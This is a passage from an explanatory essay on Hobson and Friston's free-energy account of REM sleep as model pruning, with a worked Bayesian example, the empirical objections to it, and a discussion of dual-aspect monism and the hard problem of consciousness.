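5. The model keeps generating predictions, but the senses no longer correct them. Dreaming is the experience of the model running alone.
6. Meanwhile the brain removes connections that the model does not need, so that it makes better predictions the next day.

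The theory also gives the eye movements of REM sleep a role. When something unexpected appears during waking, the brain looks for an explanation of what it sees. In REM sleep, the pons moves the eyes, and the cortex produces an explanation for the movement, such as a face worth looking at. The 1977 theory had already described dreams as the forebrain's attempt to make sense of brainstem signals. The new version specifies a process that could do this and that also operates in waking perception.

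### Why a model can improve without new information

Friston's theory describes both perception and learning as ways of reducing a quantity called free energy. In words, the formula is

free energy = complexity − accuracy

Accuracy measures how well the model predicts sensory input. Complexity measures how far the brain has to move from its prior beliefs (those held before the input) to its posterior beliefs (those held after it). "Belief" here means only a probability that the state of the brain represents, and nobody has to be aware of it. A model that accounts for every detail of one day will be accurate about that day, but some of the details will be accidents, so it will predict the next day badly, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

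Hobson and Friston argue that the sleeping brain can improve its model while ignoring the world because its posterior beliefs already contain what the day's experience showed. Similarly, a statistician can use posterior beliefs to check whether a simpler model would have done as well, without collecting more data. One method compares the plausibility of a connection strength of zero before and after the data were seen.

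Suppose that the prior belief about a connection's strength is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After a day's experience, the curve is centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its height at zero has risen from 0.40 to 1.76, so the evidence favours a model without the connection by about 4.4 to 1. Suppose a second connection has the same prior, but its curve after the day is centred on 0.8, again with a standard deviation of 0.2. The height at zero is then only 0.0007, and the evidence favours keeping the connection by about 600 to 1. Pruning the first connection and keeping the second simplifies the model with little loss of accuracy.

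The example also shows that accuracy still matters during sleep. If the brain only had to reduce complexity, the easiest way to do so would be to forget everything it had learned. Pruning works only if the brain keeps a record of how useful each connection was.

Crick and Mitchison had also thought that REM sleep removes unwanted connections, but they expected dreams to show the patterns the brain was getting rid of. Hobson and Friston thought that a wide variety of dreams helps the model cope with situations the person has never met. In their view, the model can be simple even when the dream scenes it produces are very strange.

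### Problems with the theory and evidence from sleep

The argument about complexity applies to all sleep. Hobson and Friston admitted that it does not account for the differences between REM sleep and slow-wave sleep, the deepest part of NREM sleep. The study they cited for changes in synapses during sleep was on fruit flies. If pruning happens in deep sleep or in flies, it may have little to do with dreaming. They also agreed with a reviewer that the brain does not strictly need to shut out the senses to reduce complexity, and that sleep may simply take advantage of the darkness at night.

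Sleep does not entirely shut out the senses, either. Windt (2018), in *Predictive brains, dreaming selves, sleeping bodies*, argues that dreams depend partly on the sleeper's real body, including muscle activity and signals from the organs of balance. Some lucid dreamers can even answer questions while asleep. Hobson and Friston can accommodate both if sleep only weakens the influence of the senses, but then the dreaming model does not run entirely without sensory input.

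Some recordings fit the theory. When people are awake, an odd sound in a repetitive series produces a distinctive electrical response in the brain, which many researchers interpret as a prediction error. A similar response occurs in REM sleep but apparently not in NREM sleep. This suggests that the brain still compares input with expectations during REM sleep, though it is also another sign that sounds reach the brain in that state.

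Hong's brain scans are harder to interpret. They showed activity linked to eye movements in the primary visual cortex and in areas that combine the senses, including the claustrum, which Crick and Koch had linked to consciousness. Hobson and Friston had predicted that neurons in the early visual pathway would respond less in REM sleep. The scans do not refute this prediction, because blood oxygen can reflect signals arriving in an area as well as the firing of its neurons. A better test, which Hobson and Friston proposed in 2012, would compare electrical responses to eye movements in waking and REM sleep and estimate how sensitive the neurons in each area are. They also predicted that drugs that reduce noradrenaline and serotonin would make a waking brain's responses look more like PGO waves.

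McNamara raised a different objection, that people dream of what they desire as well as what they expect. Hobson replied that his predictions include his desires. He conceded that Freud was right to connect the brain's model of the world with wishes, but still denied that dreams disguise those wishes. Including desires brings the theory closer to ordinary experience, but Friston's mathematics concerns how well a model fits sensory input, and a wish can fit that input very badly.

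Even if all these problems can be solved, the theory still describes only a function, the pruning of connections. Hobson and Friston suggested that dreams may be by-products of this process, which would explain why people remember so few of them. In that case, the theory would explain what REM sleep does for the brain without referring to the experience of dreaming.

### Is the hard problem badly posed?

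Hobson told McNamara that his work "does not attempt to solve the consciousness problem", though he thought it would make the problem easier. His answer was that philosophers had stated the problem badly. He thought the difficulty came from assuming, as Descartes did, that brain and mind are different things, which makes it very hard to see how one could produce the other.

Hobson preferred dual-aspect monism, the view that brain and mind are two aspects of one thing, which he took from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. In *ego ergo sum*, Hobson (2013) describes brain and mind as the objective and subjective domains of a single system. A scientist can study the system from outside by recording its activity, or from inside by having experiences and reporting them. On this view, neither aspect produces the other, so nobody has to explain how the brain makes a mind.

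Hobson added that scientists see no comparable mystery in how perception, memory and emotion work together. He defined consciousness as "a graded global integration of multiple cognitive functions" that represents the world, the body and the self as a whole. On this view, explaining the components and how they combine leaves no further ingredient called consciousness to explain.

The first part of this answer does not remove the problem. As Chalmers replied to a similar complaint, one can ask why certain physical systems are conscious without assuming that minds are separate from brains.

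The second part depends on what "perception" and "emotion" mean. If perception is the ability to tell objects apart and emotion is a readiness to flee or fight, combining them gives a more capable system, but one can still ask why being that system feels like anything. If the words mean seeing red and feeling afraid, the components already include experience, so combining them does not explain where experience comes from.

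Hobson's views on whether experience has effects were also unsettled. In 2013 he wrote that "awareness itself is not causal", but the same article recommends using conscious effort to change the state of the brain. A year later he and his colleagues described the mind as a possible "causal physical force". A dual-aspect theorist can reconcile these statements by saying that the effects come from one process, which can be described as either brain activity or a decision. Awareness would then have effects, but none separate from those of the brain.

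### Do two aspects need a link?

McNamara objected that calling both mind and matter physical "explains nothing", because it does not account for their very different properties. Hobson answered that arguments alone cannot refute a model, and urged philosophers to visit a sleep laboratory. That was good advice for studying dreams, but McNamara was right that dual-aspect monism is a philosophical position. Recordings from sleepers would look the same whether dual-aspect monism or Chalmers's basic laws were true.

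Hobson called for a one-to-one mapping between brain and mind, but his research shows why the two aspects need a principle to link them. A brain in dreamless sleep is active without any experience, and according to his theory so is the brain of a fetus in REM sleep. So only some brain states have a subjective aspect, and a theory has to explain which ones do and why. Spinoza avoided this question by giving everything a mental aspect, which Hobson did not do.

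His work with Friston offers a possible principle. Neural activity is physical, but it also represents probabilities, so the same event is both a change in the brain and a change in belief. According to *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming*, even a knee-jerk reflex represents an expected position of the leg, but this is at most an unconscious belief. Beliefs about sequences of movement, and about the difference between one's own actions and other people's, are supposed to come closer to experience. But the paper does not explain why adding levels should cause a belief to be felt. It also describes its theory as compatible with both physicalism and property dualism, the view that experiences are non-physical properties, so the theory cannot settle which is correct.

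Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, generalized the idea as Markovian monism. It applies to any system with a Markov blanket, a boundary through which all influence between the inside and the outside must pass. The inside of such a system can be described both in terms of physical change and in terms of beliefs about the outside. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* points out that this gives no mechanism for how consciousness comes about. According to *The Awareness-First Theory*, it also leaves open why either description should come with experience. A single cell has such a boundary, so having one can hardly be enough for consciousness.

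The best reply on Hobson's behalf comes from his old opponent Solms. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms argues that scientists should look for a more abstract description that applies to both mind and brain, instead of trying to reduce the mind to the brain. He thinks free energy provides this description. For example, the same rise in uncertainty might appear to a physiologist as a change in brainstem activity and to the person as a feeling. The physiologist would not have to explain how the first produces the second, and the shared description would explain why they change together. A defender could add that no description from outside would ever include the feeling, so a gap is to be expected if these are two points of view on one thing.

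This reply makes dual-aspect monism a reasonable view of brain and mind, and it gives researchers something to look for. But the reply assumes that the system has a point of view. A thermostat also responds to a difference between the expected and the actual temperature, and most people doubt that it feels anything. Solms would have to show why a brain feels something when a thermostat does not, and uncertainty alone does not explain this.

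### What dreaming adds

Chalmers put the difference between sleep and waking on his list of easy problems, and the control of REM sleep belongs there. But dreaming also helps to test theories of experience. A dreamer sees a street while the eyes supply nothing, and has the experience of running down it while lying still. Any theory that identifies experience with responding to the surroundings is therefore wrong.

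A dreamer still recognises people, draws on memories and reacts with fear, so dreams do not separate experience from everything the brain does. Someone who thinks experience consists of such functions can say that they continue in sleep. The most informative comparison is between dreaming and dreamless sleep in the same stage, because it removes many of the differences in chemistry and activation that Hobson studied. A dual-aspect theorist could use it to learn which brain states have a subjective side, but not why they do.
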